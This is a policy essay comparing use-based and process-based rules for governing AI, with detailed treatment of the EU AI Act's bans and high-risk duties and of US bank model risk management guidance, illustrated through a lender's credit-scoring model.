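# Process-based and application-based rules for governing AI systems

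## What the two kinds of rule are and where they overlap

Many of the rules that govern artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two kinds. An application-based rule applies to an AI system because of what people use it for. It may ban the use, as the European Union bans certain forms of social scoring, or allow it and attach duties. A process-based rule requires an organisation to take certain steps as it builds and runs its systems, such as documenting them, testing them, monitoring them in service and reporting failures. Legal scholars call such rules management-based regulation.

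The best-known application-based rules are in the EU AI Act, a law in force since August 2024 that applies across industries and sorts AI systems by their use. US bank supervisors provide a long-running example of process-based rules. They issued guidance in 2011 on how banks should handle the risk of relying on mathematical models, and replaced it with a new version in April 2026.

The EU's AI Act and the guidance from American bank supervisors both combine rules about uses with rules about conduct inside the firm. The AI Act's main duties for permitted systems are largely duties to document, test and monitor, and the bank guidance makes the amount of testing depend on what the bank does with the model.

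### Trigger and obligation

The overlap is easier to see if we separate a rule's trigger from its obligation. The trigger is the fact that brings a system or firm under the rule, and the obligation is what the rule then requires.

American chemical safety law shows that what triggers a rule can be chosen separately from what the rule requires. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress later told the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, to list dangerous chemicals and to write management practices for firms that used more than a specified quantity of them. According to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a firm above that quantity must analyse what could go wrong in each of its chemical processes, write procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify those procedures every year and arrange an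 audit every three years. These obligations are all process-based, but they are triggered by an amount of chemical, which an inspector can check in a stock record. Congress could have used the same trigger for a flat ban, or imposed the same obligations on every firm in certain industries.

The law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply this separation to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), treating when a rule should apply and what it should require as two design questions. They argue for process obligations and against fixed limits, which they consider too rigid for so varied a technology. But their threshold for applying a rule depends heavily on how a system is used. They suggest that a regulator might begin with the worst outcome a given tool could cause. For film recommendations, that is customers cancelling a subscription; for a robotic pizza-delivery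 car, it is a road accident. So even committed advocates of process rules would sort systems partly by application.

### The parties, and a lender's model

The AI Act's terms for the parties are useful outside Europe too. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and firms can build it into many different products.

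A lender's credit-scoring model is a program that turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a number, which the lender uses to grant, price or refuse a loan.

If the lender buys the program from a software firm and uses it under that firm's name, the software firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds the program in-house is both.

### Three designs for an obligation

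Regulators had settled on a few standard types of obligation long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer group them by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out.

A regulator can prescribe a design that firms must use. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter from a study of high-hazard industries, gives the example of a rule that a firm install a particular type of valve. Such a rule is easy to check because an inspector only has to see whether the valve is installed. But it suits some plants better than others, and it gives a firm little reason to look for something cheaper or safer.

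A regulator can instead set a required level of performance and measure whether it is met. For example, a limit on a factory's sulfur dioxide emissions leaves the owner free to change the fuel, fit a filter or cut production. This kind of rule depends on measurement, so the limit does little if the regulator cannot tell how much of the gas leaves the chimney.

The remaining design requires management. Food safety is the classic case. Inspectors in American meat plants used to look at carcasses and smell them, a routine known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must

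- list the hazards at every stage of processing;
- find the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or bring it down to an acceptable level;
- set a limit for each of those points and decide how often to check it;
- correct any breach, find the cause and keep the affected products off the market;
- keep records of all this.

The plant chooses its own limits and methods. It needs no approval in advance, but government inspectors may read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the building.

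Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right design depends on how easily the government can measure the result it cares about, how alike the regulated firms are, and how stable their technology is. A performance standard works when the result is easy to measure, and a prescribed design works when firms are alike and change slowly. When results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, each firm knows far more than the regulator does, so there is a case for making the firm do the analysis. That case holds only if the regulator can get firms to take the public's interest seriously in their planning and then to act on the plan.

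Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that AI belongs in this last category. Machine-learning systems pick out tumours, fly aircraft and choose advertisements, and developers keep changing them, so no regulator could prescribe how to build them all. Performance standards need measurable results, but the voluntary guidelines published so far mostly call for systems that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable" without setting numerical thresholds.

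The argument is strong for AI as a whole but much weaker for particular systems. Coglianese and Crum concede that a regulator could reasonably hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. A credit-scoring model is similarly narrow. A regulator could compare its predictions about who will repay with what borrowers later did, and could in principle require a given level of accuracy. The regulator would still have to decide which errors matter most and to whom, and people tend to disagree about that.

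The National Academies add a further type, the general duty, under which the law names the harm to avoid and penalises the firm if the harm occurs, as with liability for oil spills. They also warn that people use the labels loosely, and that some professionals call rules "performance-based" when the rules actually require a management programme.

### Four regimes side by side

With trigger and obligation in separate columns, the main AI regimes look like this.

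| Regime | Trigger | Obligation | Who does the sorting | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans | A use on the Act's list of banned practices | Stop, or do not start | Legislature | What the system does and what the provider sells it for |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Mostly process | Legislature lists the uses; provider states the intended purpose | The provider's files, and the system against them |
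| US bank guidance | Kind of firm: chiefly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Process, scaled by use | The bank | Lists of models, validation work, monitoring reports |
| Laws on large AI developers | The model's training compute, sometimes with the firm's revenue | Process | Legislature sets the number; developer does the count | The count, published safety plans, incident reports |

Process obligations fill three of the four rows. The high-risk duties are mostly, but not entirely, about process. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* lists record keeping, human oversight, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the system meets the requirements, among the high-risk duties. It also lists accuracy and robustness, which are closer to performance. Coglianese and Crum point out that the Act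 also sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data.

Until recently, the row of bans was a more or less pure case of an application-based rule. Then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new bans if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. The recitals' examples of safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. So whether the maker of an ordinary image generator may sell it at all depends on how well the maker has managed a risk. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose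 of making such material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the date these bans took effect.

The bank guidance in the table is not a regulation as the National Academies define the term, because it is not a binding command. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor control of models. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The 2026 amendments delayed the EU's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A lender's scoring model therefore faces no directly enforceable process duty under either text at the end of 2026,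 though other laws on credit and personal data still apply.

A lender would do much the same work under the AI Act and the guidance: document the model, test it and monitor its performance. But the two texts cover different lenders and models. The EU's high-risk list includes scoring individuals for credit, so the Act covers small European lenders as well as large ones. The guidance generally does not cover an American bank with $5 billion in assets, even if the bank uses a model to score borrowers. It does cover a large American bank's model for valuing its own bonds, a use the Act does not list. The texts also have different purposes. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of loan applicants, while the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A scoring model can work well for the bank financially and still treat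 some applicants badly, so the same testing procedure will find different faults depending on which harm the tester is looking for.

### Who sorts, by what test, and what anyone can check

If most of the regimes require certain processes, then the argument between "regulate uses" and "regulate processes" is largely about which systems should have to follow them.

Under the AI Act, the legislature classifies systems in advance by listing uses. The list is public and the same for everyone, but it is coarse. A model that scores applicants for a small store card is in the same class as one that scores them for mortgages. The provider also influences the classification, because the intended purpose comes from the provider's own documents. Under the bank guidance, the bank sorts its models by materiality, which combines a model's purpose with how much business depends on it. The bank can therefore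 classify the store card model differently from the mortgage model, but it also pays for the validation, so it has a reason to find its models immaterial.

Opinion is divided on whether rules for the most capable models should focus on the use, the model or the firm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large developers as such. Experts convened by California's governor after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report cautions against triggers such as a developer's headcount, which "may inadvertently ignore key players". It finds training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model,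 perhaps the most attractive option. SB 53, California's law on large developers, uses both a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold of $500 million for the developers it treats as large.

LawAI, a legal research institute that also prefers compute for now, says a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk. Compute does well on the first three. The AI Act itself uses it for general-purpose models, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also argues that developers can measure compute early and that outsiders can verify it. But compute is only loosely correlated with risk, and LawAI expects any fixed number to go out of date as developers get more capability from each operation. A use trigger is more closely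 tied to harm, because a scoring model harms people when it leads a lender to refuse them loans, but it is harder to verify from outside, because use happens on the deployer's premises and can change from one week to the next.

The obligation is also hard to check. The bank guidance describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. An examiner can easily confirm that a validation report exists, but it is much harder to establish from the file whether its writer could have stopped the model. Some process rules require only documents, so there is nothing else to check. Coglianese and Lazer recount that Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for reducing them and to have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to carry out the plan.

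The AI Act provides for outside assessors, but among the uses on its high-risk list, they currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A lender that builds its own credit-scoring model will assess for itself whether the model complies.

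## The case for regulating uses, and how the EU AI Act does it

People who favour application-based rules argue that the harm an AI system does depends mostly on where and why somebody uses it. Facial recognition software can unlock its owner's phone or pick one person out of a crowd at a demonstration, and the program may be much the same in both cases. A rule about the use can restrict the surveillance without restricting phone unlocking, which a rule about the program could not do.

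The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition depend on how it is used. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, bans employers from using AI to infer the emotions of staff, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban does not cover a shop that uses AI to infer customers' emotions from their faces, but the shop's system is high-risk and subject to the Act's main duties. The rule for employers is presumably stricter because they have power over their staff. Imbalance of power is one of the criteria the Act gives the European Commission for adding uses to the high-risk list.

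Supporters also hold that some uses are wrong however well a firm manages them. Carefully documenting, testing and monitoring a social scoring system would only make it more reliable. Process obligations improve how a firm does something, so they are of little help to a legislature that wants to ban it.

Who decides also matters. Whether the police may scan faces in the street is a question about what kind of society people want to live in, and a firm's validation team has no special standing to answer it. The firm could also lose a sale if the answer is no. A legislature can decide this in public, and voters can hold it to account afterwards.

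Finally, rules that target a list of dangerous uses put little burden on other uses. Most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the Commission wants to reserve the heavy duties for the few that pose more. A firm whose software filters spam or suggests films has little to do under the Act beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. For the riskier systems, the Commission argues that existing law does not protect people well enough, because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to show unfair treatment.

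### The American version

In the United States, this position often goes by the slogan "regulate uses, not models". Bronwyn Howell, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends a version of it in a report that HealthExec summarises in *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*. Her argument rests on the difference between risk and uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires. Classical risk management, she argues, needs figures for both the probability and the harm, and nobody can supply them for generative AI because both the systems and the people using them are unpredictable. If so, a general duty to manage risk cannot provide the protection it is meant to. Howell prefers rules for specific use cases, which she thinks allow efficient development while society learns what the technology does. She accepts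 that some people will be harmed along the way, and proposes insurance funds, possibly international, to compensate them.

Howell's argument also applies to much of the AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process that begins by identifying foreseeable risks, which is the exercise she distrusts. She even expects firms that follow the voluntary, process-based American guidelines to reduce harm more than firms that follow the EU rules, though at a higher cost.

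A list of dangerous uses is a kind of forecast, and if nobody can forecast what generative AI will do, a legislature can't either. The best answer is that a legislature can add a use once it has caused harm, as the European Union did in 2026 when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The recitals give the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason. But the new bans don't protect anyone whose picture went through such an app before December 2026, and an insurance payment would be poor compensation. Waiting for harm is a reasonable policy when the early harms are small or reversible, but a bad one when the first case could be a catastrophe, which is why some lawmakers want duties on the most capable models whatever their use.

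### The banned uses

Article 5 of the Act now lists ten prohibited practices. The Commission counts nine, because it treats the two bans on sexual material as one. They cover the sale or use of AI for:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this distorts their decisions and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result;
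- social scoring, under the conditions described below;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
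- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement;
- making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent;
- making child sexual abuse material.

Most of these bans are more complicated than their titles suggest. The ban on social scoring, for example, applies only when someone evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to bad treatment. Even then, it covers that treatment only if it occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

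The ban on live face recognition by the police works as a licensing scheme. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law that allows it. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data. The legislature decided that careful management could make an otherwise forbidden use acceptable, which contradicts the argument that some uses are wrong however well they are managed.

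Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The maximum for breaching most other duties is €15 million or 3%.

The lender's credit-scoring model passes this stage because its financial data and the loan decision belong to the same setting. A lender that marked applicants down for what they post to their friends would come closer to breaking the ban on social scoring. A lender that used AI to find people in financial distress and steer them into ruinous loans might break the ban on exploiting someone's economic situation.

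### Two routes to high-risk status

A system that is not banned may still be high-risk, and Article 6 gives two ways for that to happen.

The product route covers AI in goods that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It applies only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the amended text, a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

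*AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway et al., 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, illustrates the definition of a safety component with a lift. AI that monitors the cable for wear and stops the lift is a safety component. So is AI that controls how fast the doors close, because a fault could injure somebody, even though nobody installed it for safety. AI that chooses the most efficient order of floors is not a safety component.

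The other route is the list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, but only the specific uses named within each area count.

| Area | Uses on the list include |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
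| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, estimating the risk of reoffending |
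| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping courts interpret and apply the law, influencing how people vote |

Some entries have exclusions. The entry on remote identification excludes software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

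Almost every entry depends on what the system is "intended to be used" for. The Act required the European Commission to explain the classification rules by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until 19 May. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be legally binding, though lawyers expect national authorities to rely on them.

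Simon and colleagues point out that, under the draft, a contract term forbidding high-risk uses will not be enough on its own to keep a system out of the high-risk category if the sales brochure suggests those uses. A system can also be classed as high-risk before anyone uses it, since the provider must assess it before sale on the basis of its intended use, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The draft applies the same reasoning to general-purpose systems, where the result depends heavily on how the provider words its exclusions.

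The lender's model is on the list, but the entry for credit scoring falls under a heading about access to essential services, and the Commission's draft applies the entry only to services that count as essential. Simon and colleagues report that these include mortgages and basic bank accounts, but not premium credit cards or share trading. A model for mortgage applicants is therefore high-risk, while a model for a premium card apparently is not. An ordinary store card falls somewhere in between. If this reading survives into the final version, the category will be less coarse than the list's wording suggests, but harder to apply.

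### The exceptions, and why profiling defeats them

A system on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, any one of which is enough. In a lender's office they might look like this:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
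- an improvement to something a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of a letter that a loan officer wrote;
- the detection of patterns in past decisions, such as flagging that an officer departed from her usual practice, provided that the system does not replace or influence her assessment without proper human review;
- preparation for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's papers before the officer reads them.

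None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so the lender's model is high-risk even if a loan officer weighs the score against other factors and makes the final decision.

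The profiling rule accounts for much of the Act's reach. Nearly all systems that rank job applicants, estimate the risk of reoffending or decide who may receive a benefit use personal data to evaluate individuals, so the exceptions apply mainly to clerical tools.

The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly in its draft guidelines. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026), a provider claiming an exception must document the system's intended purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, adding human oversight does not change a system's classification, since the Act already requires it for high-risk systems. It also notes that a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking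 parts, because the authorities would judge parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Suppose a software firm sells a program that only copies the income figure from a payslip into the loan file. On its own, that looks like a narrow procedural task. If the firm sold the program as part of a package that produces a credit score, it would probably be classified the same way as the package.

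The provider makes this judgment without needing anyone's permission. It must document the assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the document to an authority on request. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form. Registration matters because it lets authorities see which firms have claimed an exception. But it misses providers that never consider the question or that decide their product is not on the list at all.

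### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The last column of the table applies them to the lender's model.

| Article | Requirement | For credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify known and foreseeable risks, reduce them, test against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, and repeat throughout the system's life | The model may refuse people who would have repaid, and do so more often in some groups |
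| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible; look for bias and correct it | Old loan records show repayment only for people who got loans |
| 11: documentation | Write a file before sale that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date | Design choices, sources of data, signed test reports |
| 12: records | Build in automatic logging | A trace of the model's operation that helps to explain a bad run of refusals |
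| 13: instructions | Inform deployers of the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | Where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of applicants |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A loan officer can set the score aside |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy in the instructions | The provider chooses the measure and states the figure |

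The requirements set no numerical thresholds. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment, so in practice the provider decides first. This weakens the claim that a use-based law takes the decision away from firms. For example, the legislature decided that credit scoring needs care, but left the lender or its supplier to decide how many wrong refusals are too many.

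Technical standards may narrow that freedom. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published one of these standards, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies on design, testing, data handling, record keeping, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers. A bank that builds its own scoring model satisfies most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on it, but it must still meet the AI Act's own terms for the risk management system, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A software company that sells the same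 model gets this relief only if it is also a regulated financial institution.

The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own conformity assessment. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. All three checks rely heavily on documents that the provider wrote. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the system, and keeps the papers for ten years.

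After sale, the provider must still collect and review information about the system's use, correct or withdraw a system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and report serious incidents. The Act counts a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, along with deaths and damage to property. Unlawful discrimination by a lender that relied on a scoring model could therefore have to be reported even if the software had not malfunctioned.

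### What falls on the deployer

A lender that buys its model from a software firm has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and it must keep the model's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the model endangers people's rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use of the model and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the routine monitoring duty, like most quality-management duties, by following their existing governance rules.

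The lender must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. Applicants can obtain an explanation of an individual decision, as EdLaw notes, and can complain to the market surveillance authority.

Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The only other deployers with this duty are those that use AI to price life or health insurance, public bodies, and private firms that provide public services. The assessment describes how and how often the lender will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The lender sends the results to the authority. Because a supplier cannot know everywhere its product will be used, requiring the deployer to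 consider its own customers partly addresses that gap.

A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose a lender buys a program that predicts which customers are likely to close their accounts, which is not a use on the high-risk list, and starts using the predictions to refuse loans. This change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk, and under Article 25 the lender takes on all the provider's duties. The original supplier must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The duties can therefore apply to the new use, as the case for application-based rules requires. But someone has to notice the change, and the lender, which is best placed to notice it, has the least reason to report it.

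The high-risk duties begin in December 2027, but they do not apply to a private lender's model already in service by then unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption comes from transitional rules that the European Union restated in 2026.

### Too broad and too narrow

Critics of lists of high-risk uses complain that broad categories catch trivial tools. The EU's legislators partly conceded this in 2026, when they wrote that the original definition of a safety component could extend high-risk status further than the danger justified. Under the Commission's draft, as Simon and colleagues describe it, the recruitment category can include software that merely generates a job description, which few people would consider as serious as software that scores candidates.

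The Act's defenders can point to the exceptions in Article 6(3) and to other limits that the Commission reads into the list. For example, decisions about workers must reach some threshold of significance, so a system that allocates office space or lunch breaks is not high-risk. These limits are sensible, and they make the list narrower and fairer. But each one replaces a simple check of whether a use is on the list with a judgment that the provider makes first. This reduces the certainty that was a large part of the appeal of using a list.

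The opposite complaint is that the list misses harmful systems. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car or home insurance, although a family can suffer badly if it cannot insure its home. It covers credit for individuals but not for companies, so it excludes a model that wrongly denies loans to small firms. The bans did not cover nudification apps until the amendment. The Act has no general clause that covers a use simply because it is harmful.

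One reply is that other laws on data protection, consumer rights and product safety still apply to uses the list leaves out. Another is that Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed, but only within the eight existing areas. The Commission could plausibly add home insurance as an essential service, but a use in a new area would need new legislation. I think these replies only partly answer the objection, because a rule that covers every important model a firm runs would apply to the home insurance model without anyone having to list it.

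The list also looks like the product of political bargaining. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where mistakes can be as serious as anywhere. It normally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. In the clearest case, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff, but an authority examining asylum seekers may use an AI polygraph, as a high-risk system, if other law allows it. An asylum seeker is in a far weaker position than an office worker, and a wrong answer could do her much more harm. Governments' wish to keep tools for their own police and border guards explains that difference much more easily than risk alone does.

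Supporters can answer that democracies settle disagreements by bargaining, and that the results are at least published, so courts, journalists and voters can examine them. By contrast, outsiders rarely see how a bank ranks its own models. This is a good defence of the legislature's right to draw the line, but it offers little to the asylum seeker and does not show that the line is in the right place.

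## The case for requiring processes, and how bank model risk management does it

Supporters of process-based rules doubt that any government knows enough about AI to reliably predict which uses will be dangerous or set technical limits that make a system safe. They want the law to require each firm to look for the dangers in its own systems and deal with them, while inspectors check the work.

Coglianese and Crum compare bans, prescribed designs and fixed levels of performance to guardrails, and duties to manage risk to leashes. A guardrail protects drivers only if the engineers knew where the road would run. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects passers-by only while somebody holds it.

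### Why fixed rules fit AI badly

The case for requiring processes starts with the variety of AI systems, which differ in their purposes, internal designs, training data and the settings that developers adjust during training. Their harms differ too. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software couldn't work out what she was. The human driver who should have taken over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring program that had learned to favour men from past applications, most of which came from men. A standard written for one of these systems, such as a rule on road sensors or hiring data, would not have addressed the problem with the other.

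The systems also keep changing, so a rule that suits them this year may not suit them next year. And because developers know more about their systems than regulators do, a regulator who writes a detailed rule may get it wrong. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A lender that deletes race from its data may still have applicants' zip codes, and a scoring model can learn much of the same information from those. The ban could also do harm if it stopped the lender from checking whether its model treats racial groups differently.

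They conclude from these premises that the firm should do the analysis. The firm would record what each system is for and how it could fail or hurt someone, adopt measures against those dangers, check the results and revise the plan. The law could also specify particular practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Requirements could be stricter where the possible harm is greater or where similar systems have already caused trouble, up to requiring the regulator's approval of the firm's plan. Regulators or outside auditors would examine the plans, test results and training records. The two scholars suggest that an outside reviewer in the Arizona case might have asked for more testing at night.

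They consider inspection essential, because firms may otherwise "go through the motions" and produce plans that nobody uses. But inspection requires some of the knowledge regulators are assumed to lack. If an agency doesn't understand scoring models well enough to write rules for them, it may struggle to judge a lender's analysis of one. Criticising a plan is easier than writing one, and an inspector can compare the plan with what the firm did and with other firms' plans. Still, an inspector who can't tell a thorough analysis from a superficial one will approve both. Process rules reduce the expertise a regulator needs, but a regulator with very little expertise will be no better at enforcing them.

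The argument is also weaker against bans on uses than against technical rules. A legislature doesn't have to understand neural networks to decide that employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions. Coglianese and Crum accept that leashes and some guardrails can coexist, and that prescriptive rules may suit specific, well-understood problems. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm himself. But they argue that firms would need a leash as well, because fixed rules don't cover dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

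### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

Large American banks have worked under an arrangement of this kind since 2011. That year the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that shaped it, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and all three agencies issued its replacement, SR 26-2, in April 2026. Both texts describe model risk management, the practices by which a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors its quantitative models.

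The first step is to decide what counts as a model. The agencies' 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. They divided a model into an input part that supplies data and assumptions, a processing part that does the calculation, and a reporting part that presents the result to whoever makes the decision. Errors can enter at any part. A credit-scoring model might calculate correctly but use out-of-date incomes, or it might give a sound estimate that a loan officer misreads.

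In the 2026 text, the agencies limited the term "model" to "complex" methods and dropped the reference to mathematical theories. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that estimates an applicant's chance of default is a model under both texts, but one that refuses everyone under 18 is not a model under the new text.

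Because this definition depends on how a tool works, it would cover the home insurance model that the AI Act's list leaves out.

The bank then keeps an inventory of its models. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted it to cover models in use, under development and recently retired, and to list each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. One party had to maintain the inventory for the whole firm, even if each department kept its own. A firm-wide inventory can reveal risks that no single department would see. If the bank uses the same unemployment forecast in its scoring model and its estimate of future loan losses, a bad forecast will make both less accurate, and the bank won't be able to use the loss estimate to detect the error in the scoring model.

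An inventory also helps when a lender uses an old system for a new purpose, such as refusing loans based on a model that predicts account closures. If the inventory records the original purpose, a reviewer can see that the use has changed. Both versions of the guidance call for fresh analysis of the new use.

Banks can't examine every model with equal care, so the 2026 text gives them a way to rank models by overall risk, which depends on inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data. Materiality reflects the model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.

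A simple formula used to score $20 billion of mortgages has low inherent risk but high materiality, and deserves a thorough review. A complex neural network that forecasts how many customers will call on Monday has high inherent risk but low materiality. A bank need only list a model it considers immaterial, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. If the bank later used the call forecast to decide how much cash to hold, it would have to rank the model again.

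### Testing and independent validation

Development begins with a clear statement of what the model is for, since nobody can test whether a model works without knowing what it should do. The developers then test the model on data they didn't use to build it. For a credit-scoring model built on loans from 2019 to 2022, an out-of-sample test might use other borrowers from the same years. An out-of-time test might use loans from 2023, to see whether the patterns in the earlier loans lasted.

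The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to test models with extreme inputs and unusual market conditions, and to check how much the result changes when inputs change slightly. If an extra $10 of monthly income changes an applicant's estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. When tests show a weakness, managers should change the model, rely on it less, limit its use or start again.

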